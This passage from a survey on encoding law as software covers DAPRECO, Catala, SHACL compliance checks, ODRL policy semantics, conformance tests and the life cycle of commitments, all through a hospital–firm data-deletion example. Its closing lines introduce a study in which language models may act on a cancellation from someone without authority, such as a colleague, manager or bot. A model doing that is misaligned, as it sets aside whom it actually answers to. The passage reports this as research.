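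DAPRECO uses LegalRuleML as its file format and input/output logic as its method of inference. Its terms come from PrOnto, a shared vocabulary for privacy law that defines categories of data, purposes of processing and roles. The roles include the "controller", which decides why and how to process data, and the "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf. In the records example, the hospital would probably be the controller and the firm the processor.

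The rules fall into obligations, permissions and constitutive norms. A constitutive norm defines what counts as something. In an example from Wiles, signing a contract makes a person an employee, and employees have permission to enter the office. The GDPR needs such norms because many of its duties apply only to a controller or a processor, so a program must first establish whether a firm is one.

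DAPRECO also had to represent events in detail, so it uses reification, which turns an event or a state into an object that other statements can refer to. The firm's deletion of the records would be one such object, and further statements could add that it happened on day 29 or that a subcontractor did it.

This makes the formulas precise but very long. Wiles reproduces an example by DAPRECO's authors about a rule that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. In words, the formula runs roughly as follows:

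```
For every person x and time t:
  if    a state e1 exists at t, where
          e1 is "e2 or e3",
          e2 is "not e4",
          e3 is x being blond,
          e4 is x wearing a tie,
  then  it is obligatory that an event e5 exists at t, where
          e5 is x leaving the room.
```

Wiles supports the approach but concedes that no lawyer will ever write such a formula. He tried using GPT-4 as a translator, but the results were mostly poor. Experts have built knowledge bases like DAPRECO mainly by hand, and they would also have to revise the formulas whenever the law or its accepted interpretation changed.

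Formal rules also leave some questions of judgement for people to decide. For example, the GDPR requires a controller to report certain data breaches "without undue delay". A formula can include "undue" as a named condition, but somebody still has to decide whether a two-day delay is undue.

### A general rule and its exceptions in Catala

Tax and benefit laws usually leave less to judgement, because they calculate an amount from numbers and dates. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present Catala, a programming language for such laws. They observe that a statute normally puts the general case first and its exceptions later, while programmers tend to write the special cases first. If the code puts the special cases first, a lawyer will struggle to compare it with the statute. In Catala, programmers keep the statute's order and put the code for each paragraph directly below its text.

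French family benefits are a good example. An income cap affects what better-off households receive, but article L755-12 of the Social Security Code lifts the cap for families with one child in the overseas territories. A simplified version in Catala's style might look like this:

```
definition benefit equals
  amount_with_income_cap

exception definition benefit
  under condition overseas_territory and children = 1
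  consequence equals amount_without_income_cap
```

The program calculates the benefit by checking the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it uses the value from that exception, and if none applies, it uses the general rule. So a family with one child on Réunion gets the amount without the cap, and a family in Paris gets the amount with it. If two exceptions apply and the code does not rank them, the program stops with an error. Merigoux and colleagues regard such an error as a sign of a mistake, either by the programmer or in the law.

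These steps belong to Catala's formal semantics. Catala also translates into ordinary programming languages, so an institution can use the rules without replacing its existing computers. Merigoux and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof that the central step of this translation preserves meaning. While writing it, they found that a theorem they had expected to hold was false and had to prove another. The proof covers only the core of the language, and they compared it with the working translator by eye.

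They then wrote the whole family benefits calculation in Catala. It draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, and the program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. On their test cases, it gave the same results as the French state's official online simulator. But the simulator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so they also read its source code, which is part of an open-source project called OpenFisca. They found that OpenFisca had left out the exception in article L755-12. The project corrected the mistake after they reported it.

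This was a single error, and the designers of the rival language found it. Another careful team working in a conventional language might have found it too. But the test cases had shown no difference between the two programs, and the fault affected real families. Agreement on a set of test cases is therefore weak evidence that two programs implement the same law.

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers could read Catala. They showed 18 law students with no programming experience the code for part of a US tax provision, after deliberately adding a mistake to the code. After a question session, seven students were willing to certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the mistake, so the other five were prepared to approve faulty code. Merigoux and colleagues call the results very encouraging after a two-hour course. The students were French and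 didn't know US tax law, so lawyers working in their own field would probably do better.

### Rules as code in government

Writing laws as programs is also called "rules as code". Tax offices have done some version of this for decades, and Wiles considers tax software the clearest success in the field. Its inputs are mostly numbers that already exist in digital form, and most of the legal reasoning is arithmetic.

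There have also been expensive failures. Merigoux and colleagues describe the French military's payroll, which must account for 174 bonuses and supplements. The state tried three times to modernise the software and eventually scrapped the system, after some military families received payments of 3 cents. In the United States, a faulty implementation of the Covid-19 relief rules left nearly a million people with the wrong payment or none. Merigoux and colleagues chose these cases to argue for a new language, but a better notation might not have prevented all of them.

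They put much of the blame on how governments organise the work. In the French administrations they studied, lawyers first write a prose description of the law, and programmers then write code from that description, often without consulting the statute. Staff interviewed at one administration said the description was often ambiguous and programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but budget limits reduced their number and quality. Code written this way implements one department's description of the law, and another institution would have trouble tracing it back to the original text.

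Some provisions are hard to code even when they contain only numbers. Section 121 of the US tax code lets a person who sells their home keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free, or $500,000 for some married couples. For other couples, the program must rerun the calculation for each spouse as if they had never married, then add the two limits. A surviving spouse may use the higher limit if the couple met the conditions just before the death, so the program must apply the rule as of an earlier date. Catala can express both provisions, but Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to code about 15% of the section.

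Provisions that call for judgement are much harder to code. Merigoux and colleagues left them out when they designed Catala, which is meant for areas of law where the terms are already well defined. A Catala program could calculate the day by which the firm must delete the hospital's records, but somebody would have to enter whether the firm had deleted them.

### Compiling duties on AI services into checks

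Some duties on AI services are about evidence, such as a duty to log or explain each decision. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) presents a prototype that turns such duties into automatic checks. A compliance officer writes each duty as a short structured record, which states what the duty applies to, what must be present and how serious a breach would be. After a person approves the record, a compiler translates it into a check in SHACL, a W3C standard for testing whether data has a required form. The same record always produces the same check.

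For each decision, the AI service produces an evidence graph, a set of linked statements about the decision, the model behind it and any explanation. The checks run on this graph. Organisations can combine the checks into profiles, so a service that operates in several countries can be subject to a different set in each without any change to its code.

Sharma and Kunkel tested the prototype on an AI scheduler that shares out computing time between research groups. To measure how unequally it treats two groups, one check divides the difference between their hours by the larger amount. If one group gets 600 hours and the other 450, the result is 150/600, or 25%, and the check reports a violation if the threshold is 20%.

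Sharma and Kunkel ran 24 validations on evidence they had written by hand, and the checks caught the planted failures whenever the profile contained the relevant duty. One decision without an explanation passed the US and Chinese profiles but failed the EU one. The median validation time ranged from 14.6 to 61.6 milliseconds, depending on the profile, and the slowest run took 270.4 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a scheduler that makes decisions every few seconds, but they have not yet tested the checks on thousands of decisions.

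The prototype leaves people to decide what a regulation requires, which measure of fairness to use and where to set the threshold. Sharma and Kunkel describe their fairness check as a simplified illustration. As with the derivatives reporting rules, two compliance officers could write different records for the same article of the EU's AI Act.

The checks can also fail without anyone noticing, because each one applies only to items with a particular label. If the hospital's check looked for a "patient record" and the firm's service used the label "health record", the check would find nothing to test and would report no violation. Sharma and Kunkel recognise this risk and plan to add an automatic test for mismatched labels.

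## When do two systems reach the same verdict on the same obligation?

The hospital's evaluator and the firm's evaluator can reach different verdicts on whether the firm complied, even with the same policy and event log. To prevent this, a standard has to define one verdict for every combination of policy and log, including those with gaps. This has been hard to do for the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). Researchers have proposed formal semantics for it since 2004, and W3C made it a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, in 2018.

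ODRL began in 2000 as a language for digital rights management, which controls how people may use songs, films and e-books. *ODRL* (Champin and Wenning, 2026) describes the early version as closely tied to copyright. Organisations now also use the language in data spaces, arrangements for sharing data under agreed rules. A data space would suit the hospital's records.

### The parts of an ODRL policy

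*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) divides a policy into four core components. An asset is whatever the policy covers, such as the 1,200 records. A party either grants the policy (the assigner, here the hospital) or receives it (the assignee, here the firm). An action is an operation such as reading or deleting, and a rule permits, prohibits or requires an action. A constraint sets a condition on a whole rule, while a refinement narrows one component, for example to the first ten pages of a document.

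ODRL rules can also have other rules attached to them. A duty is something a party must do before it may use a permission, such as paying for a song before playing it. A remedy is what a party must do after breaking a prohibition, and a consequence is what it must do after failing to perform an obligation or a duty.

In shortened form, the hospital's terms might look like this:

```
{ "@type": "Agreement",
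  "assigner": "hospital", "assignee": "firm",
  "target": "records",
  "permission": [{ "action": "ex:analyse" }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "action": [{ "rdf:value": "ex:send",
      "refinement": [{ "leftOperand": "ex:destination",
        "operator": "neq", "rightOperand": "EU" }] }] }],
  "obligation": [{
    "action": "delete",
    "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lt", "rightOperand": "day 30" }],
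    "consequence": [{ "action": "inform",
      "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "dateTime",
        "operator": "lt", "rightOperand": "day 31" }] }] }] }
```

Here `lt` means "less than" and `neq` means "not equal to". The prefix `ex:` marks words that the hospital would have to define itself. The prohibition has no remedy because the hospital's terms don't state one. The 24-hour deadline for notification is written as a fixed date because ODRL has no standard way to count from an event. *ODRL Open Issues* (Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino, 2026) lists such deadlines among the features users have asked for.

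### A dispute over two printers

*A Formal Foundation for ODRL* (Pucella and Weissman, 2006) showed that two people could follow the specification of an early version of ODRL and still have no way to settle a dispute. In its example, Alice owns two printers, and she and Bob agree in ODRL that Bob may use Printer One or Bob may use Printer Two. Alice thinks she can choose which one, and Bob thinks he can. The specification described the language in English and left open who chooses. Its editor, Renato Iannella, told Pucella and Weissman that Bob was meant to choose. But he could not answer all their other questions, because some raised points nobody had considered, so Pucella and Weissman had to guess.

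They translated the main parts of ODRL into first-order logic, a standard mathematical language for statements about objects. A program can then take a set of agreements and a record of relevant facts, such as payments, and ask whether a person may do something. It runs two tests, which together give four possible answers:

| | Agreements imply a prohibition | Agreements do not imply a prohibition |
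|---|---|---|
| **Agreements imply a permission** | Query inconsistent | Permission granted |
| **Agreements do not imply a permission** | Permission denied | Permission unregulated |

If the firm asked whether it may train a model on the records, the answer would be "unregulated", because the hospital's terms don't mention training.

Pucella and Weissman also proved that finding the answer is NP-hard for the part of ODRL they studied, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The difficulty comes at least partly from conditions that depend on another policy not holding, such as "if Alice is not permitted to print the report, she may display it". Their proof uses such conditions to encode a logic puzzle. Each permission to print stands for a true-or-false statement, and each agreement stands for one clause. The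 permission to display then follows only if the puzzle has no solution, so a program that answers the question about displaying also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

The specification had not defined this kind of condition clearly either. After removing it, Pucella and Weissman gave an algorithm whose running time is at most proportional to |E| × |A|⁸, where |E| is the length of the record of facts and |A| is the total length of the agreements. Doubling the length of the agreements multiplies that limit by 256. This is a worst case, and they expected realistic agreements to allow faster methods.

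Some of the problems they found had nothing to do with logic. For example, the specification didn't define whose agreements count. Suppose Bob keeps his diary on his computers at home and at work, and his sister Alice writes an agreement that lets her read it. The home computer accepts agreements from anyone, while the work computer accepts them only from managers. Alice can then read the diary at home but not at work, even if both computers interpret her agreement correctly.

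### Rival readings of the current version

Salas and colleagues report that Simon Steyskal and Axel Polleres proposed a semantics for version 2.1 of the language, whose possible results include "permitted", "conditionally permitted" and "conditionally prohibited". Marina De Vos and others later translated policies into logic programs to check them against regulations. The official standard for version 2.2 still defines the meaning of policies in prose.

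A W3C community group is drafting a semantics for ODRL. Under W3C's *Formal Semantics*, an ODRL evaluator should take a policy, a description of the state of the world and a request, and return a report. Evaluators may represent these inputs differently, but the draft requires them all to reach the same result. It explains most rules through examples with expected outcomes. However, the section that should define the report is unwritten and contains only a note saying so. Minutes from W3C (2025) already listed the report as a topic to discuss. In July 2026, the page of W3C's *ODRL Community Group* still listed the semantics as a draft.

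One of the draft's examples lets a customer called Billie play a song, with a duty to pay €5. The duty has a constraint that the day is Sunday. *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, by Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, describes several ways to read such a constraint, and three of them give different results for this policy.

| What Billie does | Only Sunday plays require payment | Billie must pay first and play on a Sunday | Billie must make the payment on a Sunday |
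|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on Tuesday without paying | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Plays on Sunday without paying | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Pays on Wednesday, plays on Sunday | Permit | Permit | Deny |

The W3C draft uses the reading in the second column. The reading in the third column follows the wording of the 2018 standard more closely, under which a duty is fulfilled only if its constraints are satisfied and the party has performed the action. But Bonatti and colleagues point out that some of the standard's examples seem to rely on the other reading.

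The hospital's deletion clause has the same problem. If a constraint is part of what the firm must achieve, the firm has to delete the records before day 30. If a constraint determines when an obligation applies, as in the W3C draft, the obligation applies only until day 30. A firm that still had the records on day 31 could then argue that it no longer had to delete them.

The hospital might try to avoid this by making deletion a duty attached to the permission to analyse. But ODRL defines such a duty as a pre-condition, so the firm would have to delete the records before it could analyse them. Bonatti and colleagues give a similar example, a rule that a company may collect personal data but must delete it within a month. They suggest that the pre-condition might be only that the party agrees to the duty in advance, but ODRL doesn't define such an agreement.

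When an ODRL policy assigns a duty to several parties, it is unclear whether all of them must perform it jointly, any one of them can perform it, or each must perform it separately. A contract might need everyone's approval, for instance, while one payment is enough for a bill. It is also unclear whether one payment covers every later use or only the next one. ODRL offers no way to choose between these meanings, although each is useful in some cases.

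### When does a log violate a policy?

Salas and colleagues offer a complete definition for a simplified version of the language, which they call ODRL Lite. They treat the event log as a database table and each rule as a search through it. Call the log ω and let e be an event in it. A policy consists of a set of permissions P, a set of prohibitions F and a set of obligations O. The expression match(r, e) is true if event e meets every condition in rule r. The log violates the policy if at least one of these statements is true:

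| Rules | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | ∃e ∈ ω such that match(r, e) is false for every r ∈ P | The log contains an act that no rule permits |
| Prohibitions | ∃e ∈ ω and ∃r ∈ F such that match(r, e) is true | The log contains an act that a rule forbids |
| Obligations | ∃r ∈ O such that match(r, e) is false for every e ∈ ω | An act that a rule requires is missing from the log |

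An ordinary database can check all three with standard queries, so an organisation would not need special reasoning software.

Suppose the firm receives the records on day 0, analyses them on day 10 and deletes them on day 20. The policy permits analysis, prohibits sending the records outside the EU and requires deletion before day 30. Three evaluators can treat the events in this log differently.

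| Event | Forbidden by default | Forbidden by default, except acts that fulfil an obligation | Permitted by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: receive | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| Day 10: analyse | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Day 20: delete | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Verdict** | **Violated** | **Violated** | **Complied** |

The definition by Salas and colleagues gives the results in the second column. The firm did what the hospital wanted, but the policy didn't expressly permit receiving or deleting the records. Bonatti and colleagues make an exception for acts that fulfil an obligation, which permits deleting the records but not receiving them. An evaluator that permits acts by default reports compliance because the firm deleted the records in time and did nothing the policy forbids.

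Under the strictest of these rules, the firm could not have complied, because it was obliged to delete the records but had no permission to do so. The hospital can repair the policy by adding permissions to receive and delete the records.

Salas and colleagues also describe a program that cleans up such a policy before comparing it with another. It removes any part of an obligation that the permissions don't cover. They argue that this leaves the meaning unchanged, but by their own definition it changes the verdict in this example. No log could satisfy the policy before the clean-up, whereas afterwards a log that recorded only the analysis would satisfy it, even if the firm kept the records forever. The program would delete the clause that the hospital probably cares about most.

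### Choosing a default rule

The default also determines whether the ban on sending records abroad has any effect. If everything is forbidden unless the policy permits it, the ban is redundant, because the firm has no permission to send the records anywhere. If everything is permitted unless the policy forbids it, the ban is needed to keep the records in the EU, and the firm may send them to anyone there.

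Salas and colleagues prefer the forbidden-by-default rule because data sharing requires caution. A drafter who wants actions permitted by default can add a single permission that covers every action. But in their system, a permission cannot create an exception to a prohibition. If the hospital bans all transfers outside the EU but wants to allow transfers to one laboratory in Switzerland, it has to rewrite the ban.

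Bonatti and colleagues adopt a forbidden-by-default rule too, but only provisionally, because the ODRL standard has no way to state which default applies. The W3C draft instead gives the evaluator an optional setting for acts that the policy neither permits nor prohibits. This lets each organisation choose a suitable rule, but it would probably cause disagreements if the setting stayed outside the policy. The hospital could run its evaluator with one setting and the firm with another, and both would be using the software correctly. A portable language should record the default in the text that the parties agree to.

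Even if the parties agree on a default, they still have to decide which events the policy covers. The firm's log may also show an invoice sent to another customer on day 12. The hospital's policy doesn't permit that, so an evaluator that applied a forbidden-by-default rule to the whole log would report a violation. Bonatti and colleagues note that ODRL has no way to define the scope of a policy. In their example, a music seller's policy requires a listener to pay €2 online before playing a song, but a bank's policy governs the payment and might forbid it.

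### When the log is incomplete

An evaluator also needs a rule for acts that the log doesn't mention. Salas and colleagues make the closed-world assumption that such acts did not happen. This is a separate choice from the default rule, which is about what a party may do, although Rodríguez-Doncel and colleagues combine the two in one of their requirements.

In the following cases, the evaluator permits acts by default, and the log lacks one entry.

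| What the firm did | Missing entry | Verdict with a complete log | Closed-world verdict | Cautious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the records on day 20 | The deletion | Complied | Violated | Unknown |
| Sent records to Brazil on day 12, then deleted its copies on day 20 | The transfer | Violated | Complied | Unknown |

Because of how a violation is defined, the assumption harms the firm in one case and protects it in the other. Adding an event to a log can show that a party fulfilled an obligation, but never that it obeyed a prohibition. A firm that controls its own log therefore benefits from recording every deletion and leaving out transfers.

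Incomplete log entries can also affect the verdict. In the semantics of Salas and colleagues, any condition on a missing value counts as false. Suppose the log shows that the firm sent a file but leaves the destination blank. The hospital's prohibition applies if the destination is not in the EU. That condition counts as false, so a permitted-by-default evaluator finds no violation. If the hospital had instead used a forbidden-by-default rule and permitted sending only to the EU, the blank destination would cause a violation. The two policies give opposite verdicts on this entry, even though they seem to have the same effect.

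Salas and colleagues consider closed-world reasoning, which assumes that an event missing from the log did not happen, natural for policies about using data. This assumption is reasonable if every access goes through a system that records it, but less so for a deletion by a subcontractor or a copy on an employee's laptop. However, an evaluator that never assumes a log is complete can never confirm that the firm sent nothing abroad. The parties could reduce the problem by stating in the policy for which kinds of events the log must be complete.

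### Comparing policies before the data moves

The hospital and the firm may want to know whether their policies are compatible before they exchange records. The hospital publishes an offer, and the firm's agent writes a request describing what it intends to do. Salas and colleagues compare the two using query containment, a method from database theory. Policy p is contained in policy p′, written p ⊑ p′, if every possible log that satisfies p also satisfies p′, which means p is at least as strict as p′.

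Suppose the hospital's offer permits the firm to receive, analyse and delete the records and requires deletion before day 30. The firm could send one of four requests, each with the same permissions unless the table mentions a change:

| Firm's request | Contained in the offer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete before day 20 | Yes | Every log that meets this deadline also meets the hospital's |
| Delete before day 30 | Yes | The policies are equivalent |
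| Delete before day 60 | No | Deletion on day 45 satisfies the request but not the offer |
| Delete before day 30, and train a model | No | The offer does not permit training |

If the hospital only wants its conditions met, it can accept either of the first two requests, but if the parties want identical terms, it can accept only the request with the 30-day deadline. For policies without internal conflicts, Salas and colleagues prove that a program can test containment by checking that the offer permits everything the request permits and that, for each obligation in the offer, the request contains one at least as strict. The European project UPCAST uses their implementation to help parties negotiate in data marketplaces.

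The comparison is harder when people write the same rule in different ways. A cinema could let adults watch a film for €10 and children for €5 with one complicated permission or two simple ones. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) presents a method for rewriting policies into a common form. The method first breaks complicated conditions into simple alternatives. It then splits each range of numbers at every value that appears in either policy, and removes any piece of a permission that is identical to a piece of a prohibition.

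For example, suppose the hospital lets the firm analyse its records but not those from before 2010, and the firm asks to analyse only records from after 2015:

```
Offer:    may analyse; must not analyse if year < 2010
Request:  may analyse if year > 2015

Split the offer's permission at 2010 and 2015:
  year < 2010
  year = 2010
  2010 < year < 2015
  year = 2015
  year > 2015

Remove the piece that the offer prohibits:
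  year < 2010

Look for the request among the remaining pieces:
  year > 2015   (found)
```

The request is contained in the offer, and the program only had to look for an identical piece. The method also produces an equivalent policy with no prohibitions, so a tool that supports only permissions can use it.

Obligations cannot go through the same process, because splitting "delete before day 30" at day 20 would create three obligations: to delete before day 20, on day 20, and between days 20 and 30. The firm would have to delete the same records three times. The method therefore leaves obligations as they are, and doesn't handle consequences or remedies. It also treats every name as a separate thing, so it cannot infer that a paediatric oncology record is a kind of health record.

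The rewritten policy can become very large. A permission with no conditions splits into 5¹⁰ pieces, or nearly 9.8 million, when it is compared with a rule that mentions two values for each of ten attributes. This is a worst case, and most real policies are probably much simpler. Salas and colleagues have built a prototype but have not yet published tests of its speed.

Missing values may cause another problem. Suppose a log shows that the firm analysed a record but not which year the record came from. The original offer permits this, because its general permission has no condition on the year and its prohibition doesn't match a blank value. The rewritten offer doesn't permit it, because every permission now has a condition on the year that a blank value can't satisfy. The proof that rewriting preserves meaning appears to assume that every event has a value for each attribute, but the paper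 allows blank values.

### The case for repairing ODRL

Nicoletta Fornara, who has worked on both the W3C draft and one of the academic proposals, argues that a party cannot comply with a policy unless it understands the policy as its author does. In a tutorial, Fornara (2026) says that only a formal semantics can guarantee this shared understanding. But Salas et al. and Bonatti et al. both define ODRL mathematically, and their definitions differ on whether an act that fulfils an obligation needs its own permission and whether one assignee can perform an obligation for the others. Two programs could each implement one of these definitions perfectly and return different verdicts, so a standard has to choose one.

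People who use ODRL in data spaces report similar problems. *An ODRL Profile to join them all for Data Spaces* (2026), from the European data-sharing initiative Gaia-X, says that implementations use ODRL differently. It proposes a common profile, a set of additions to ODRL for a particular field, to unify these uses. It also says that the standard's usual notation is not for "normal Humans" and suggests a simpler one with arrows.

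Iannella, who led ODRL from the start, doesn't think these problems require a new foundation. In *A future path for ODRL* (2026), a talk at a W3C workshop, he called the original model "sound and robust" but said it needed additions. For enforcement, he proposed translating ODRL into languages such as Cedar that existing software can apply. This partly answers Joshi and colleagues' complaint about enforcement, although Cedar has no built-in obligations either.

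His view of the model is compatible with much of the criticism. Every attempt at a formal semantics has kept the basic division into parties, actions, assets and rules, and most of the disputes are about how an evaluator should interpret those parts. Some of the gaps, however, require new elements, such as a way to state the default rule or the scope of a policy.

Rodríguez-Doncel and colleagues have collected over 30 requirements for version 3.0. They used an AI model to find candidates in 22 scientific publications, 155 issues in the project's public repository and 713 messages on its mailing list, then checked the results themselves. They consider an official formal semantics the most important requirement. Their list also includes policy comparison and a way for a person to delegate limited powers to an AI agent. They don't expect all the requirements to be included in the standard, because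 some conflict with each other.

The workshop took place in London in July 2026. W3C's *Workshop Agenda* (2026) included a session to plan a new working group, which could turn the proposals into a standard. According to W3C's *Meeting* (2026), the community group hoped the working group would first meet in late October 2026.

### What should a conformance test suite contain?

Developers run a conformance test suite, a collection of cases with known correct answers, to check that their software follows a standard. Each ODRL test would need a policy, a log, the time of evaluation and the expected verdict. It would also need the reason for the verdict, because two evaluators could both return "violated", one because of a transfer abroad and the other because of a deletion without permission.

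The most useful tests are those on which reasonable evaluators currently disagree. For the hospital's records, they could include the following:

| Log | Question the test settles | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The firm receives, analyses and deletes the records in time | Does an act need express permission? | Complied or violated |
| On day 31, the log has no entry about deletion | Does a missing entry mean that nothing happened? | Violated or unknown |
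| The firm sends a record, and the destination is blank | How does the evaluator treat missing values? | Complied, violated or unknown |
| Two firms have the duty to delete a shared copy, and one does so | Must every assignee act? | Complied or violated |
| The firm notifies the hospital on day 30 and deletes the records on day 35 | Can a party restore compliance after missing a deadline? | Complied or violated |

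Under the full semantics of Salas and colleagues, the last log is compliant because the firm performed both the consequence and the original obligation, though late. If the firm had sent the notice but kept the records, the verdict would be "violated". Their semantics for ODRL Lite, which has no consequences, gives "violated" in both cases. The suite would also need a case evaluated before the deadline, because both semantics count an obligation as violated if its act is missing from the log, even when the duty is still pending.

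Developers could generate further tests by rewriting a policy without changing its meaning. An evaluator should return the same verdict for both versions on every log. Running both versions of the hospital's offer on a record with no year would reveal the problem with blank values. To test comparison, developers could have systems determine which of two policies is stricter.

Rodríguez-Doncel and colleagues propose different levels of conformance for different types of software, such as programs that check whether a policy is well formed, authorise requests or monitor behaviour. A program that only checks a policy's form could pass the tests for its level without ever producing a verdict on the firm's log.

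Part of such a suite already exists. In 2025, Wout Slabbinck and others published a format for evaluation reports, a set of tests and an evaluator. Salas and colleagues note that the evaluator is incomplete because it follows the W3C draft, which is itself incomplete. Someone has to decide which answers are correct before more tests can fix that. Even a finished suite would only sample the possible policies and logs, so it could miss disagreements, just as test cases did not reveal the error in the French benefits simulator. An ODRL suite would therefore need to keep growing as users found new disagreements.

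## How should the language treat deadlines, breaches and conflicting duties?

On day 5 the firm still has the hospital's 1,200 records, but it has done nothing wrong because the deadline is 25 days away. An evaluator that can return only "fulfilled" or "violated" would be wrong either way. A portable language therefore needs more than two verdicts, and it has to define which events move a duty from one verdict to another.

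### The life of a duty

Suppose the firm misses the deadline, notifies the hospital at noon on day 30 and deletes the records on day 35. Its two duties might then go through these states:

| Time | Event | Duty to delete | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The parties agree the terms | Created | Created |
| Day 0 | The firm receives the records | In force | Created |
| Day 5 | None | In force | Created |
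| Start of day 30 | The deadline passes | Violated | In force |
| Noon on day 30 | The firm notifies the hospital | Violated or compensated | Fulfilled |
| Day 35 | The firm deletes the records | Compensated | Fulfilled |

A duty is "created" when it is part of the agreement but its condition has not yet been met. "Compensated" means that the firm broke the duty and later made up for it. This should be a separate state from "fulfilled", because a hospital choosing a firm for its next project will want to know that this one was 5 days late. "Waived" would apply if the hospital had released the firm from the duty on day 20.

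The entry for noon on day 30 is uncertain because the hospital's terms don't specify whether the notice replaces the deletion or is required as well. Some duties end when the deadline passes. For example, a hotel that gave away a guest's room last night can only pay compensation. Other duties should still apply after they are breached, and deletion is surely one of them, so the notation needs a way to mark which kind each duty is.

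Such a life cycle can easily fail to cover a missed deadline. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) defines one as a set of program rules. A commitment is "conditional" until its condition holds, "detached" afterwards, and "violated" if the debtor then cancels it. The rules include a timeout only for conditional commitments, so a detached commitment is not violated when its deadline passes. A firm that announced on day 10 that it would never delete the records would be in violation at once, but a firm that silently kept them would never be. Silent inaction may have mattered less in the planning software the rules were written for, but it is the most likely way for the firm to break this duty.

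Meneguzzi and colleagues do deal with another practical problem, performance in instalments. A customer who owes $10 can pay $6 and then $4. Similarly, the firm might delete 700 records on day 12 and 500 on day 20. An evaluator that looked for one event covering all 1,200 records would not find it, so the semantics has to allow partial performances to be added together.

The firm's own report that it has deleted the records may not count as performance. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which one AI agent delegates work to another. The second agent owes nothing until it accepts the request. When it finishes, it submits evidence, which the first agent checks against an agreed criterion before the commitment counts as discharged. The terms change only when both agents agree to a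 new version. In tests, agents using the scheme scored 10.2 points higher than rival set-ups on a measure of how well they reported and handled failures. The tests compared whole coordination methods, so they don't show how much of the gain came from these rules.

The life cycle in the table suits a duty to achieve something once. A duty to maintain a state works almost the other way round:

| | Achieve something once | Maintain a state |
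|---|---|---|
| Example | Delete the records before day 30 | Keep the records encrypted until deletion |
| Earliest possible fulfilment | As soon as the firm does it | At the end of the period |
| Earliest possible violation | When the deadline passes | At the first lapse |

The hospital's ban on sending records abroad works like a duty to maintain a state. It has no end date, so an evaluator can never return "fulfilled", only "no violation so far". The drafter could fix this by ending the ban once the firm has deleted every copy.

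Treating the first lapse as a violation is sometimes too strict. If a manufacturer promises an airline to keep an engine in running order, both sides expect the engine to wear and the manufacturer to repair it. The manufacturer's duty is to restore the engine whenever it fails, so the contract should set a time limit for repairs. Similarly, a hospital might accept a five-minute lapse in encryption but not a five-day one.

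### Commitments that outsiders can check

Much of this work builds on that of Munindar Singh, whose *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) defines a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, under the rules of a group G that also settles disputes between them. For the deletion duty, G might be a data-sharing scheme that both organisations have joined.

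Singh then lists six operations on a commitment and who may perform them.

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it | In the records example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | Usually the debtor | The firm accepts the terms |
| Discharge | Satisfies it | The debtor, by bringing about p | The firm deletes the records |
| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, within the group's rules | The firm withdraws |
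| Release | Lets the debtor off | The creditor or the group | The hospital waives deletion |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The new debtor or the group | A subcontractor takes over the deleting |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Another hospital takes over the study |

Cancel and release both end a commitment that nobody has performed. If a log recorded only "ended", a reader couldn't tell whether the firm had cancelled the commitment or the hospital had released the firm from it. Singh argues that agents need some freedom to cancel because circumstances change, but that the rules for cancelling matter as much as the conditions for success.

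Singh's 1999 account leaves out time, so a deadline has to go inside p. In later work he used the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which no longer names the group and has the same four slots as an obligation in Symboleo. In his lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh 2019), a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it, a point the original list did not settle. Under that rule, the hospital could still hold the firm to account even if the subcontractor kept the records.

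Singh developed commitments partly because he disagreed with the way agents exchanged messages in the 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, was drafting a common language for agents based on an earlier language, Arcol. In Arcol, an agent could properly inform another agent of something only if it believed the statement and believed that the other agent did not.

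In 1998 he objected that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. Many agents have no stored list of beliefs, and two agents with identical lists may act differently. The only evidence of compliance would be the designer's word, so a programmer could make any agent compliant by adding a comment that the program is correct. The rule also forbade some ordinary messages, such as ending a negotiation with "Okay, so the price is $5", because the other side already knew the price.

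Commitments are public, so they avoid this problem. A bidder at an auction owes the price even if she never meant to buy, and the firm must carry out the deletion whatever its agent intended when accepting. The hospital's agent and the auditor need only the terms and the log to check the commitment.

### Who may cancel a promise?

AI models don't reliably apply the rule about who may release a debtor. Wei, Shen and colleagues tested six language models in a simulated workplace chat (*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, 2026). The model promises a team member that it will do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final. Then someone cancels the request: the person who made it, a colleague whom that person named to decide, an unrelated colleague, a manager or a bot. When the agenda arrives, the model either books the room or doesn't.

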